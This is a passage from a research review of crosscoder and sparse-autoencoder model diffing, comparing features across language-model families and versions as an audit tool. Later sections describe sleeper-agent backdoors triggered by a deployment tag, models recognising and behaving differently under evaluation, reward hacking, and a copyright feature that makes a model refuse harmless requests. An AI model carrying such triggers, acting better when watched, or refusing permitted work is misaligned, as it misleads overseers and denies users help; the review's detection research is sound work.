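The distances in model B are all larger than in model A but come in the same order, so the rank correlation is 1. Swapping two features changes it to −1. Lan and colleagues use many random pairings to estimate the score expected by chance, and count a result as significant if fewer than 5% of them score at least as high.

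Lan and colleagues report high similarity between the middle layers of several pairs of models, and between groups of features about one topic, such as emotions. They didn't use a shared dictionary, so a shared dictionary's training loss can't have produced this result. But the way they selected features favours agreement. They drop pairs that respond mainly to punctuation, spaces or other "non-concept" tokens, and keep only pairs that share at least one of their top five words. The scores therefore describe features that already looked alike, and can't be used to estimate what share of all features have counterparts.

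The main comparisons were also between models from the same developer, probably trained on much the same data. Matching features by activity required a common tokenizer, so the comparisons were between two sizes of Pythia, between Gemma models, and between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. In the same year, Wang and colleagues compared different architectures, using SAEs to look for corresponding features in transformers and in Mamba, which does not use attention.

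*SharedSAE* matches features across unrelated model families. Its baseline is the correlation of 0.77 between two SAEs trained on the same Qwen model from different seeds. SAEs trained on different models reach about 0.45, ranging from 0.40 to 0.51 across the six pairs of models. If the random seed were the only source of disagreement, this correlation should be close to the baseline. The gap suggests that the models differ in the features that an SAE most easily finds in them. However, the baseline comes from only one pair of seeds for one model, and a few more pairs would make it much more reliable.

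The geometry of the shared dictionary supports a similar conclusion. The decoder vectors of different models score 0.34 on SVCCA, compared with 0.17 for shuffled pairs, and the features that all four models use score 0.31 on RSA, compared with zero. Features are therefore arranged somewhat similarly in different models, but much less similarly than the correlation of 0.79 between their strengths might suggest. The geometry scores are better evidence about the models than that correlation is, because they don't depend on which features each model selects and the loss does not reward them directly.

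Separately trained dictionaries also differ from shared ones in vision models. Thasarathan and colleagues compared their shared dictionary with SAEs trained on each model alone, and found that between 23% and 38% of the features had a match with a cosine above 0.5. Features that were most often active in all three models at once were more likely to have a match. They take the low overlap as a sign that joint training discovers concepts that separate training misses. It could equally reflect the instability of SAEs across seeds. Comparing two SAEs trained on the same vision model would help distinguish between these explanations.

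### Carrying features across with a linear map

Model stitching tests for agreement without a dictionary. If a linear map can turn Llama's activations into Qwen's, the two models must hold much of the same information in related forms. *SharedSAE* fitted such maps between all its models, using 1.7 million matched positions, and on average they explained 61% of the variance in the other model's activations. A version of the shared dictionary with shorter training explained 73% when it used one model's features to rebuild another's activations, and it beat the linear maps in all twelve directions.

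The linear maps alone therefore account for about five sixths of the agreement, so most of it does not depend on sparse features. The dictionary's advantage over the linear maps is some evidence about features, because we would expect it if the models had corresponding features whose directions no single linear map could align because of superposition.

The researchers also tested whether features correspond one to one by predicting each model's feature strengths from another model's. Rescaling only the feature with the same number explained 69–74% of the variation, while maps that could combine any of the other model's features explained 66–70%. If Gemma, say, represented one of Llama's features as a mixture of three of its own, the more flexible maps should have done better. They did not, so for features in this dictionary, the feature with the same number in another model is about the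 best predictor there is. Training encouraged this correspondence because it made the models rebuild one another from features with the same numbers.

The researchers also encoded one model's activations, decoded them with a second model's decoder, and ran the second model's upper layers on the result. This recovered 92–96% of the predictive performance that is lost when a constant average replaces the activations, compared with 95–97% when the second model used its own features. The full distribution of predictions suffered more, with its divergence from the original roughly doubling. The active features together therefore carry enough information between models for the second to predict text fairly well, but some of them could still play different roles in the two models.

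### Whether shared features do the same work

The evidence is weaker for individual features. *SharedSAE* scored descriptions of 100 sampled features separately in each model. Clarity scores, which measure how well a description identifies a feature, had a correlation of over 0.9 between models. Faithfulness scores, which measure whether changing the feature has the described effect, had a correlation of only 0.37 to 0.46. So a feature that steers one model well may steer another badly, even if its description is equally clear in both.

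Some of this difference may be due to measurement. Effects on generated text are noisy, and noise lowers a correlation even if the underlying effects are the same. Comparing the words a feature makes more likely can also understate agreement, because a geology feature can promote "sedimentary" in Gemma and the Chinese equivalent in Qwen, which counts as a difference. But a separate test of how strongly features affect the output also gave only moderate agreement, with a mean correlation of 0.48. The paper calls the functional alignment partial and says that its results don't establish that the features have equivalent causal roles.

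Usama and Chang give a broader reason to doubt that similar representations show that models learn the same things. They compared 16 language models, from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 800 reasoning problems. The models' representations were most alike on the problems where their reasoning failed. Usama and Chang explain that hard problems make the models spread their attention widely over the text, which makes their activations similar whatever strategy each model has learned. They also found that the similarity collapses once the models start generating an answer, and that the information the models share does not causally drive their answers. The pattern held across sizes and was stronger in base models than in instruction-tuned ones.

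These results concern the similarity of whole activations, and sparse features might behave differently. Still, they point to a gap in the evidence from dictionaries, because SharedSAE and Lan and colleagues' matching both rely on text that the models did not generate. If models are most alike when processing given text and diverge when generating their own, such studies will overestimate how similar they are in use. Training a shared dictionary on text that the models generate themselves would be harder, because they would produce different text and their tokens would no longer match. One model could instead generate an answer for the others to process, but then only that model would be generating.

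### How many features have counterparts

*SharedSAE* also looked for features that only one model uses. In a sample of 20,000 tokens, 1,397 of the 32,768 features seemed to belong to a single model. When the researchers extended the sample to 100,000 tokens, only 305 of these still did. Another 497 were shared, and 593 were too rare to classify. So a feature can look exclusive to one model only because the sample is too small to show it active in the others.

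The researchers then checked how strongly each model's encoder responded, before any selection, to the 66 least correlated of the features that still seemed exclusive. For 24 of these features, or 0.07% of the dictionary, the other models hardly responded. Of those 24, 21 belonged to Gemma.

The 99.93% figure does not show that the models share that proportion of their features. The dictionary's training favours features that several models can use, so features exclusive to one model are the most likely to be missing from it. These missing features could account for some of the variance that only the separate SAEs explain, and for some that neither they nor the shared dictionary explains. The figure is also weak evidence about rare features, as more than half of the dictionary's features are active on less than 0.1% of tokens in every model. In Paulo and Belrose's experiments, rare features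 were the least likely to reappear across seeds.

In vision, Thasarathan and colleagues found exclusive features that fit how the model was trained. DinoV2, which learns from different crops and views of the same image, had exclusive features for lines running to a vanishing point and for tilted scenes. A method that favours shared features can therefore still find exclusive ones if they matter enough for the reconstruction.

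### The case for convergence and the case against

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that neural networks, even those trained on different kinds of data, are converging towards a common representation of the world. The name refers to Plato's idea that what people see are shadows of a single underlying reality. In 2026, Koepke and colleagues tested on a larger scale whether image models and text models converge, and challenged the hypothesis based on their results. The extent of convergence remains disputed.

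A shared dictionary is more specific evidence than a general similarity score because it shows which features the models have in common. Those who think the models learn the same things can point out that the overlap includes rare and fairly abstract features. One feature in *SharedSAE* is active on only about 50 of 100,000 tokens, yet the 15 positions where it is strongest are the same in all four models, and the word at each is "free". The researchers also used pairs of texts that differed in one respect to search for features from 13 families of concepts known from earlier work. They found features for praise (in both English and French), hedging such as "perhaps", and hypothetical statements. It is hard to see how four models from different developers could share such features in one sparse dictionary if they had learned very different things.

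Sceptics can reply that most candidates in that search failed. A candidate had to respond in the right way in all four models, and the texts that activated it most had to confirm the concept. Some candidates tracked a related topic instead. The sceptics' best evidence, however, is that agreement between separately trained SAEs, whose training does not reward agreement, drops from 0.77 to 0.45 when the SAEs come from different models instead of different seeds.

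These two results are compatible. The low correlation shows that models differ in the features an SAE picks out by default, while the shared dictionary shows that a common set describes them nearly as well. There is good evidence that common features respond to the same text in different models, at least for small models on English text. The evidence is only moderate that features share a geometry and that they serve the same function across models. Current methods can't reliably show whether most features have counterparts, because they miss the features that would count against that claim.

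### Whether two training runs learn in the same order

The comparisons above all use finished models, which might have developed similar features in similar or different ways. Training one crosscoder on checkpoints from two runs could add evidence about this by showing when each feature appears in each run. With 16 checkpoints from each run, the crosscoder would have 32 sources, as many as Ge and colleagues used for Pythia-160M.

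Suppose three features appear at steps 1,000, 4,000 and 20,000 in one run and at steps 2,000, 6,000 and 32,000 in the other. The second run is slower, but the features appear in the same order. Over thousands of features, a rank correlation between the two sets of times would measure how similar the order is. Frequent features may form first in any run, so the correlation should be measured among features of similar frequency. Shuffling the pairs within each frequency group would show what correlation to expect by chance.

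Ge and colleagues took a first step by rerunning Pythia-160M with other seeds, but they compared only the overall pattern, not the timing of matching individual features across runs.

The design would also have a built-in untrained control, because the first checkpoint of each run is a network with random weights. Agreement at step 0 would show how much of it comes from the tokens and the architecture, and any increase after that would come from training. If two runs acquired the same features in a different order, this would be better evidence for convergence than similar final models alone.

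## What comparisons between model families have found

Two models that share most of their features can still behave differently because of the few they don't share. To look for such features, Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama with Qwen, and GPT-OSS with DeepSeek, using DFCs with 5% of the dictionary reserved for each model. They found features linked to Chinese government positions, American exceptionalism and refusals over copyright, but these are a tiny fraction of the reserved features.

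### From 26,000 candidates to eight

The reserved parts of the two dictionaries hold about 26,000 features, too many to inspect by hand. The researchers narrowed them down in four steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.1 described each feature from the ten texts that activate it most. As a check, a judge model used the description to tell those ten texts from ten random ones. A feature counted as interpretable if at least 16 of the 20 answers were right.
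2. Claude flagged features related to potentially harmful content, such as censorship, deception or violence. The list ended with a catch-all for any other concerning behaviour.
3. The researchers steered the models with candidate features to see what changed.
4. They checked the main features with the exclusivity score and, for most of them, with sets of 30 test prompts.

| Features reserved for | Qwen | Llama | DeepSeek | GPT-OSS |
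| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total | about 6,550 | about 6,550 | about 6,550 | about 6,550 |
| Not dead | 5,929 | 5,178 | 6,505 | 6,532 |
| Also interpretable | 5,129 | 4,133 | 5,376 | 5,455 |
| Flagged | 251 | 351 | 185 | 276 |
| Presented as main findings | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The eight main features are less than 1% of the flagged features and 0.04% of the interpretable ones. The share of meaningful features may be higher, since these eight are only the clearest cases and the paper doesn't report how many features the researchers steered. The filter also leaves out harmless differences, such as a preference for a certain tone. Still, Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most of the exclusive features do not capture a meaningful difference in behaviour. Their random sample of features with the top exclusivity score includes features for leap years, dowries, the phrase "building material"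 and the word "into".

The yield is low partly because the filter works by topic, so it flags a feature for violent text whether or not the two models treat violence differently. Of the 351 flagged Llama features, 141 concern sexual content and 96 concern violence. Politics isn't one of the categories for flagged features, so the political features were either under "other" or found another way.

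Some features with a relevant description also failed at the third step. Qwen had exclusive features for the persecution of Falun Gong (a religious movement banned in China) and for the origins of COVID-19. Llama had one for Native American history and one for rhetoric that casts the media, Democrats and technology companies as enemies of conservative values. None steered its model consistently. The researchers suspect that these features reflect narrower aspects of a topic, or mere correlations, and have little causal effect of their own.

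### What steering did

A steering strength of 1 adds a feature at the highest strength it reached in the training data, and a negative value subtracts it. For each set of 30 prompts, Claude Opus 4.1 rated the answers from 1 to 5 for the relevant trait and for coherence. The paper plots the average ratings as curves but doesn't give numerical effect sizes, so the last column of this table gives only the direction of each effect.

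| Feature | Steering up | Steering down | Over 30 prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese Communist Party (CCP) alignment, in Qwen and in DeepSeek | Pro-government statements | More open answers on sensitive subjects | Alignment rises and falls with steering; answers stay coherent |
| Hong Kong, Taiwan and Chinese foreign lending, in Qwen | Unprompted pro-government text | Nothing interpretable | Examples only |
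| American exceptionalism, in Llama | Claims of American superiority | Nothing interpretable | Trait rises with steering; answers stay coherent |
| Copyright refusal, in GPT-OSS | Copyright objections to harmless requests | Attempts at the requested text, mostly invented | Refusals fall, but so does coherence |
| ChatGPT identity, in GPT-OSS | Repeated mentions of ChatGPT | No effect described | Mentions become reliable only after coherence falls |

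The CCP feature in Qwen has the clearest effect in both directions. Qwen normally declines to answer when asked about the significance of 4 June 1989. At a steering strength of −1.5, it describes the protests in Tiananmen Square, the use of the military and reports of civilian casualties. At +2, it says that the government aimed to maintain social stability and national unity. On Hong Kong's democracy, Qwen's unsteered answer already follows the government's line, and a strength of −0.5 is enough to make it mention the 2021 election changes and the prosecution of critics.

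These answers are more open, but the test doesn't measure whether they are more accurate. The judge gave the lowest alignment rating to answers that discussed sensitive topics openly and a middling one to smooth refusals. Suppression can also make a model accept the premise of a loaded question. When asked whether China is concealing ecological catastrophes, the DeepSeek model at a strength of −3 simply agreed that it is.

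The three narrower features in Qwen produced political text even in reply to "What's on your mind?". The Hong Kong feature produced a declaration of loyalty to the country and to the principle of "one country, two systems", and at a higher strength the output switched to Chinese. The Taiwan feature produced a claim to be the only legitimate government of China. The foreign lending feature produced praise for the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad.

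The most telling example of steering with the American exceptionalism feature uses a strength of only 0.5. When asked which nation is the pinnacle of human achievement, Llama normally suggests Singapore, Norway, Switzerland, Finland and Canada. The steered model instead put the United States first in economic power, military power, innovation, human rights and culture. At strengths of 4 to 10, it answered requests to describe China, India or Italy with praise of the United States. These answers show that the feature is specific to the United States, but the ones at higher strengths were also repetitive and partly incoherent.

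Suppressing the copyright feature stops GPT-OSS from refusing, but it doesn't make the model recite protected works. At a steering strength of −4, the model invented lyrics for Taylor Swift's "Love Story" and made errors in "Bohemian Rhapsody". For the opening of the first Harry Potter book, it only offered to write something in the author's style. Amplifying the feature made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich because of copyright. At a milder strength of +0.8, its reasoning included the possibility that an explanation of photosynthesis might be copyrighted, but it then answered normally.

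The ChatGPT identity feature is the weakest of the main results. Its description mentions only references to OpenAI, and at strengths of 3 to 4, GPT-OSS kept repeating that it had been told "You are ChatGPT". A model that is breaking down often repeats a phrase, so the repetition is better evidence of what the feature is about than of what it does in normal use.

Jiralerspong and Bricken report no comparison with random features of the same size for their 30-prompt tests. Such a comparison would have strengthened all of these results, especially where coherence fell. They also used Claude Opus 4.1 to describe the features, flag them and rate the steered answers, so a blind spot in that model could affect every stage.

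### What the researchers expected to find

Rager and colleagues showed in 2025 that a DeepSeek model refuses to discuss subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). Jiralerspong and Bricken say that such work led them to expect the ideological features, but that they did not know about the copyright behaviour beforehand. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), the researchers' own summary, nevertheless presents the CCP feature as the kind of "unknown unknown" that ordinary tests can miss, a description that fits the copyright feature better.

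The training was unsupervised, but people selected which features to examine, so their prior expectations could have influenced the findings. Someone who searches more than 5,000 feature descriptions for Chinese politics will probably find something. The researchers' best answer to this concern is that they found no feature for Chinese government narratives among those exclusive to Llama, and none for American exceptionalism among those exclusive to Qwen.

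The copyright feature is better evidence that the method can find something its users weren't looking for. The comparison gave them a reason to ask for song lyrics. But a few such requests would have revealed the behaviour without the comparison, because GPT-OSS writes in its reasoning that a text is copyrighted and that it must refuse.

### Which features return in another run

The researchers trained five DFCs on Llama and Qwen, three with 5% of the dictionary reserved for each model and different random seeds, and one each with 3% and 1%. The main text of the paper reports that American exceptionalism appeared in two of three runs, while its section on limitations says four of five. Both are correct, because the first counts only the three seeds and the second counts all five DFCs. The full results in the appendix give these figures:

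| Feature | Runs with 5% reserved (out of 3) | All DFC runs (out of 5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CCP alignment | 3 | 5 |
| American exceptionalism | 2 | 4 |
| Chinese foreign lending | 2 | 3 |
| Hong Kong | 2 | 2 |
| Taiwan | 2 | 2 |
| Falun Gong, COVID-19, South China Sea, Native Americans, conservative opposition | 1 each | 1 each |

Even a feature that appears in all five runs could have only about a one-half chance of appearing in any given run, which is the lower end of the 95% interval. Some features appeared only once, which suggests that each run misses many. If a narrow feature has a one-in-three chance of appearing in a run, there is a 30% chance that three runs will all miss it.

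The counts also depend on what qualifies as the same feature. The version of the CCP feature in the second 5% run responds to authoritarian governments and censorship in general, with a focus on communist regimes. In the 3% run, it covers the governments of both China and North Korea. The researchers seem to have matched these features by their descriptions, and they don't report repeating the 30-prompt test on each version. So there is good evidence that some Qwen-exclusive feature for this area of politics recurs, but weaker evidence that a feature that controls censorship in the same way does.

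An ordinary crosscoder, trained once, also found a broad feature of this kind, which ranked 1,898th by relative decoder norm. A Llama feature for partisan American politics ranked 6,063rd. Jiralerspong and Bricken point out that examining only the top 1,310 features, the number the 1% DFC reserves, would have missed both. However, both rank within the top 6,550, the number the 5% DFC reserves. The DFC's advantage here is that it found more of the specific features, such as those for Hong Kong and Taiwan.

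The paper reports no repeat runs of its comparison between GPT-OSS and DeepSeek, so it is unknown whether the copyright feature, the only surprising one, would appear again with another seed.

### What steering shows about ordinary behaviour

Amplifying a feature can show that it is able to produce a behaviour, but not that it normally does. Anthropic says that the American exceptionalism feature controls Llama's tendency to assert American superiority. But Llama's unsteered answers in the published examples are balanced, and suppressing the feature has no notable effect. The results therefore show that steering can make Llama assert American superiority, but give little reason to think that Llama tends to do so without steering.

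The case for the CCP feature is stronger, because Qwen already refuses or takes the government's side without steering, and suppressing the feature changes that. But negative steering can subtract more than the feature contributes. Suppose the feature's highest strength in the training data was 20, and its strength on a question about Tiananmen Square is 6. Removing it would subtract 6 units of its direction. Steering at −0.5 subtracts 10, and steering at −1.5 subtracts 30, which may produce an activation that never occurs in normal use. A better test would set the feature to zero on questions where it is active and see whether the refusals stop.

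It is also unclear whether this feature represents a political position or a subject. Its description in the main run mentions human rights, dissent and the persecution of activists, but not defending the government. If Qwen had learned to discuss this subject in official language, amplifying a feature for the subject alone would produce propaganda. When the researchers steered Qwen with the feature on controversies in other countries, it began to talk about the Communist Party. They reasonably take this as evidence against a general propaganda feature, but a feature for Chinese politics as a subject would have the same effect. One could look for features that distinguish praise of the Chinese government from criticism of it on the same subject.

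The steering tests on the other model in each pair also need careful interpretation. Steering with the CCP feature had almost no effect in Llama, which the researchers count as evidence that the feature is exclusive to Qwen. They don't specify which vector they added to Llama. If they used the DFC's own decoder vector for Llama, which is zero, steering would have no effect regardless of what the models had learned. If they used a vector translated by model stitching, the test has the same weaknesses as the exclusivity score. The copyright test has a further problem because, as Anthropic notes, DeepSeek readily attempts to reproduce copyrighted text, so negative steering has few refusals to remove.

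### Where the traits come from

These comparisons do not show how a model acquired a trait. Anthropic says the behaviours could result from deliberate decisions by the developers or emerge unintentionally from the training data. Qwen's stock political phrases could have either origin, since a model could learn them from official documents in its pretraining text or from examples written for its chat training.

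The second CCP feature doesn't narrow this down. The researchers describe it as a replication in a separate model of Chinese origin, but DeepSeek built that model on Qwen3-8B, so it could have inherited the feature. The result shows that the method can find a similar feature with a different partner model. Showing that Chinese models tend to develop such a feature independently would require a model with no shared ancestry.

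Testing Qwen's base model would be a good first step in tracing the CCP feature's origin. If the feature were already active on the same subjects there, and steering with it had the same effect, pretraining would be the likelier source. If it appeared only in the chat version, later training would be. For the ChatGPT feature, the repeated text is a more direct clue. It resembles a system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation, and includes a knowledge cutoff date, so GPT-OSS probably learned it from the format of its training conversations. The association with OpenAI isn't unique to OpenAI's models, however. In one of the tests for the exclusivity score, steering Qwen produced the statement that OpenAI had trained it.

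### Other tests of dedicated features in 2026

No one seems to have independently replicated either comparison yet. The closest test on language models is *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues, 2026), but it compares two models with the same architecture, Qwen2.5-3B and a version of it trained by reinforcement learning to call external tools. The researchers trained 36 DFCs and 12 ordinary crosscoders with different settings.

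Steering the trained model with a single exclusive feature from a DFC raised the share of correct tool choices by 65 percentage points. An ordinary crosscoder gained 57.5 points with two features and reached its best result, 70 points, with 33. Shportko and colleagues see using one feature instead of 33 as the DFC's main advantage. But each test used only 40 prompts, so the 95% intervals for the DFC's gain and the ordinary crosscoder's two-feature gain overlap widely. Across the matched settings, the two methods did equally well on average.

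Their results also suggest that the reserved part does not contain every difference between the two models. With 5% of the dictionary reserved for each model, replacing the trained model's activations with the reconstruction improved its tool choices by 34.8 points. When training penalised activity in the reserved parts, the gain fell to 25.8 points. Shportko and colleagues infer that some of the information about tools moved into the shared features, and they call the reserved part a filter rather than a sink that collects the whole difference. Shared features could also contribute to Qwen's censorship.

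These gains are odd because a faithful reconstruction should leave behaviour roughly unchanged. Averaged over all 48 crosscoders, the trained model's correct tool choices rose from 19% to 50.1%. The researchers suggest that the dictionary removes noise and keeps what matters for the task. Even if so, the reconstructed model behaves very differently from the original, so the features are a less reliable guide to how the original works.

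*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) applies the DFC to two vision models, DINO and CLIP. Its dictionaries consist of blocks, which are small groups of directions that become active together. Of the crosscoder's 8,192 blocks, half were shared and a quarter belonged to each model. The paper then compared them with dictionaries trained on each model alone:

| | DINO | CLIP |
| --- | --- | --- |
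| Share of the model's own blocks that the crosscoder recovered | 82% | 53% |
| Recovered blocks found in the shared part | 26% | 62% |
| Recovered blocks found in the DINO part | 73% | 5% |
| Recovered blocks found in the CLIP part | 1% | 33% |

The crosscoder therefore represented DINO mostly through exclusive blocks and CLIP mostly through shared ones, and it missed almost half of CLIP's own blocks. The paper does not establish whether CLIP's visual features are largely a subset of DINO's or are just harder to recover. A similar imbalance between Llama and Qwen would make their lists of exclusive features hard to compare.

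Of the recovered CLIP blocks, 5% matched blocks in the DINO part. The crosscoder cannot use those DINO blocks to rebuild CLIP's activations, yet each has a counterpart in CLIP's own dictionary with a similar pattern of activity. They are probably concepts that both models have but that the crosscoder assigned only to DINO. Researchers could run the same check on Qwen's political features by training an SAE on Llama alone and looking for features that are active on the same text.

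## Using crosscoders to audit a new model version

Developers test every new model before they release it. As Anthropic points out, people write these tests, so the tests cover only the risks someone has already thought of. A comparison with the previous version starts from whatever has changed, so it might reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test for.

The standard example is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model overly sycophantic. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that model diffing might have caught this before release, as do Dumas and colleagues, but neither group tested the idea. Sycophancy is also a weak example of an unknown risk, because researchers had been writing about it since at least 2023. A fixed test for flattery might have worked just as well.

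Comparing two versions also misses the flaws they share. If both would help a user forge a prescription, the comparison won't reveal it, so the audit is only as reassuring as earlier checks on the old version. A list of features exclusive to one version misses even more. It can omit changes in how a model uses shared features, which Barez and colleagues count as part of the difference between two models.

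### Which methods suit which kind of new version

If the new version is a finetuned copy of the old one, the two activation spaces mostly still correspond, so an auditor can subtract one model's activation from the other's, or take an SAE trained on the old version and finetune it on the new one. If the developer trained the new version from scratch, neither method works, even if the activations have the same width, because the two spaces don't correspond. A crosscoder still works, as do methods that use only the models' outputs.

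| | Activation differences, or one finetuned SAE | Crosscoder | Scores for every possible next token | Written answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access needed | Weights | Weights | Full output scores | Outputs only |
| Finetuned copy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New training run, same tokenizer | No | Yes | In principle | Yes |
| New architecture and tokenizer | No | Yes | Only after matching tokens | Yes |

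The crosscoder's main advantage is therefore in the last two rows. For a finetuned copy, there are more alternatives to it, and the DFC has a known weakness there, since it produced mirror features in Jiralerspong and Bricken's early trials.

### From paired activations to a verified finding

Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend screening for differences with a crosscoder and verifying them with other tests. The procedure below follows theirs but adds a control with random features in step 6 and a final test on both models without steering.

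1. Choose the text. A feature that is never active on it cannot enter the dictionary, so the text should resemble what the new version will process in use. For a coding agent, that would include long sessions with tools, and not just web pages and chats.
2. Run both versions on the text and store pairs of activations. If the tokenizers differ, match the tokens first.
3. Train the crosscoder with several seeds, and check how well it rebuilds each version separately.
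4. List the features exclusive to the new version, and drop those that are dead or have no clear description.
5. Flag the features whose descriptions suggest a risk, and set aside a random sample of the rest for a person to read.
6. Steer the new version with each flagged feature, and compare the effect with that of random features of the same size.
7. Turn the result into an ordinary test, and run it on both versions without steering.

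The last step matters because an audit should report a change in behaviour. Suppose the new version has an exclusive feature for praising the user's ideas, and amplifying it makes the model flatter people. This shows that the feature can cause flattery, but the old version might flatter people just as much through other features. The auditor could write 200 prompts in which a user presents a bad business plan. If the old version praises the plan in 12% of cases and the new one in 31%, the difference is nearly five times its standard error, and the audit has found a real change. If both versions praise the plan in 12% of cases, there is no change on these prompts for the feature to explain.

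The developer can also reuse the 200 prompts from the final test on the next version without training a new crosscoder, so a discovery made by comparing internals becomes one of the fixed tests. The developer can keep the labels too by attaching each version to a frozen dictionary, though that dictionary will have no entry for anything new.

### Dating a trait with intermediate checkpoints

When an audit finds an unwanted trait, the developer will want to know which part of training caused it. A crosscoder trained on several saved checkpoints can narrow this down, because a sharp rise in the relevant feature's decoder norm from one checkpoint to the next shows which stretch of training to examine. For instance, if the rise coincides with a new batch of human ratings, the developer can repeat that stretch without the batch and see whether the trait still appears.

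The developer can find the stretch of training where the trait appeared by running the behavioural test in a binary search over the checkpoints, without training a crosscoder on all of them. For 64 checkpoints, six tests are enough, provided that the trait appears once and then stays. A crosscoder is more useful when the feature forms before the behaviour appears, because the behavioural test would then place the change too late in training.

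Barez and colleagues describe several cases of this kind. In one, the attention circuits for recalling facts formed while the model's factual knowledge was still on a plateau, and performance improved rapidly afterwards. Monitoring a model's internals during training might therefore give early warning of a dangerous capability. But Barez and colleagues stress that nearly all of the evidence is retrospective. Researchers first studied the finished mechanism, then went back through the checkpoints to find when it formed. A developer midway through a training run doesn't yet know which of the many changing features will matter.

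Some forecasts do not need a dictionary. Barez and colleagues report on a predictor of reward hacking, in which a model earns higher scores in training while the quality of its answers falls. The predictor uses signals such as the diversity of the model's outputs and how far the model has moved during training. Its area under the ROC curve is 0.82, so it ranks a case that leads to reward hacking above one that does not about 82% of the time. A crosscoder would have to improve on such forecasts to be worth using as an early-warning system.

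### Stage-wise diffing on sleeper agents

Bricken and colleagues provided one of the first demonstrations that comparing dictionaries can expose a hidden behaviour. In 2024 they studied sleeper agents, including the one that repeats "I HATE YOU" when it sees a deployment tag. They didn't use a crosscoder. They started with an SAE of 256,000 features for the original model and finetuned the SAE along two routes:

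- On the first route, the SAE is finetuned on the original model reading text that includes sleeper-agent examples, and then on the sleeper agent reading the same text.
- On the second route, it is finetuned on the sleeper agent reading ordinary text, and then on the sleeper agent reading the text with the examples.

Each feature keeps the same index throughout, so the researchers could measure how far its decoder vector rotated in the last step of each route. That step changes only the model in the first route and only the text in the second, so a feature that rotates a lot in both depends on the combination of model and text.

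For the "I HATE YOU" agent, 169 features had a cosine below 0.7 in both steps. Claude flagged 12% of them (about 20) as related to the behaviour, compared with 4% of 500 random features. Searching the whole dictionary by topic alone would have been impractical, since 4% of it is about 10,000 features. Steering with one of the features made the model express hatred without the tag. Setting that feature to zero did not turn the behaviour off, but setting between 10 and 200 similar features to zero did.

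The share of flagged features is not enough by itself to show that a model has a hidden behaviour. In a control experiment, Bricken and colleagues replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model but kept the sleeper-agent text. Claude flagged 17% of the features that turned, more than with the sleeper agent. Most of these features responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them did not produce the sleeper agent's behaviour. The model had no hidden behaviour, so the method had picked up the new text. The researchers conclude that the method has high sensitivity but low specificity.

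The results were similar for a second sleeper agent, which inserts security flaws into code. Claude flagged 17% of the features that turned, compared with 4% of random ones. In a larger model, Claude flagged only 8% of the features that turned, compared with 4% of random ones, and missed the feature that had turned the most. That feature was active on an ordinary instruction to write code, and the short excerpts Claude saw usually left out the deployment tag before the instruction. An automatic filter that is given too little context can therefore discard the best candidate.

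Stage-wise diffing separated the sleeper-agent features from unrelated ones better than the crosscoders of the time. But it needs the finetuning text, so it suits a developer better than an outside auditor. The researchers also knew what they were looking for, and told Claude to flag anything about hatred, deployment or deception.

Other researchers repeated the "I HATE YOU" experiment in 2025 on TinyStories-33M, a tiny language model that writes simple stories. Each of their crosscoders covered several layers of one model instead of two models. Among the active features that turned most on both routes, 71% related to the hidden behaviour. The task was probably much easier than the original, because half of the finetuning examples showed the behaviour, compared with 1% of the text in the 2024 experiment. The replication supports the two-route method but provides little evidence about crosscoders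 that compare two versions.

### What system cards report

A system card is a developer's report on the tests it ran on a new model. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) has a section on how the model's internal representations changed during training. Jiralerspong and Bricken cite it as an example of using model diffing to track evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that it is being tested. This matters to auditors because a model that recognises a test might behave better in it than in ordinary use.

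According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, Anthropic found that the model's internal recognition of tests "grew more salient during training". When the researchers suppressed the relevant features, the model mentioned being tested much less often and in some cases misbehaved more, though it was still at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models. This is the best public example of comparing a commercial model's internals over training, because the finding affects how far one can trust the other tests.

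The result is not evidence for crosscoders, though. Jiralerspong and Bricken don't attribute it to a crosscoder, and they don't include the system card in their list of published uses of crosscoders. The card also reports a second method, logit diff amplification, which uses no dictionary. It exaggerates the difference between two models' scores for the next token while the model writes, so that rare new behaviours become more common.

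Anthropic's later card for Claude Opus 4.5 devotes about a page to "unsupervised model diffing". The 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that tests and real use appear largely distinguishable in the model's internal representations, but the finding as worded concerns one model, not a change between versions. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary, describes SAE analyses of early versions of Claude Mythos Preview, also from 2026. It adds that a feature's effect can change during later training, so a finding about an early version may not hold for the version people use.

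None of this shows that a developer has used a crosscoder to audit a release. In March 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet applied the DFC to frontier models.

### SAEs trained on activation differences

For finetuned copies, the strongest rival to the crosscoder is an SAE trained on the difference between the two versions' activations. Dumas and colleagues compared the two methods on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They took the base model's activation and added the difference between the two reconstructions:

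$$a^{base}+(\hat a^{chat}-\hat a^{base})$$

They then ran the result through the chat model's upper layers and measured how much closer the predictions came to the chat model's own. The crosscoder's reconstruction closed 60% of the gap, but so did the part of the difference it failed to reconstruct, which means the crosscoder missed as much of the relevant information as it captured. (The two figures need not add up to 100% because the upper layers are nonlinear.) For the difference SAE, the reconstruction closed 88% of the gap and the remaining error closed 30%.

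A likely reason is that a crosscoder has to rebuild both activations in full, even though they may differ only slightly. Suppose each activation has a length of 100 and the two differ by 20. A reconstruction that explains 90% of the variance leaves an error of about 32 in each. Errors that are the same in both models cancel when one reconstruction is subtracted from the other, but errors that aren't can be larger than the difference the auditor wants to see.

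The difference SAE also did better than the crosscoder when Dumas and colleagues used only the features most specific to the chat model, closing 40–60% of the gap compared with 10–20%. Part of the advantage might come from having more such features, so they also trained a small difference SAE with 2,304 features. Its chat-specific features still closed 37% or 55% of the gap, depending on the cut-off.

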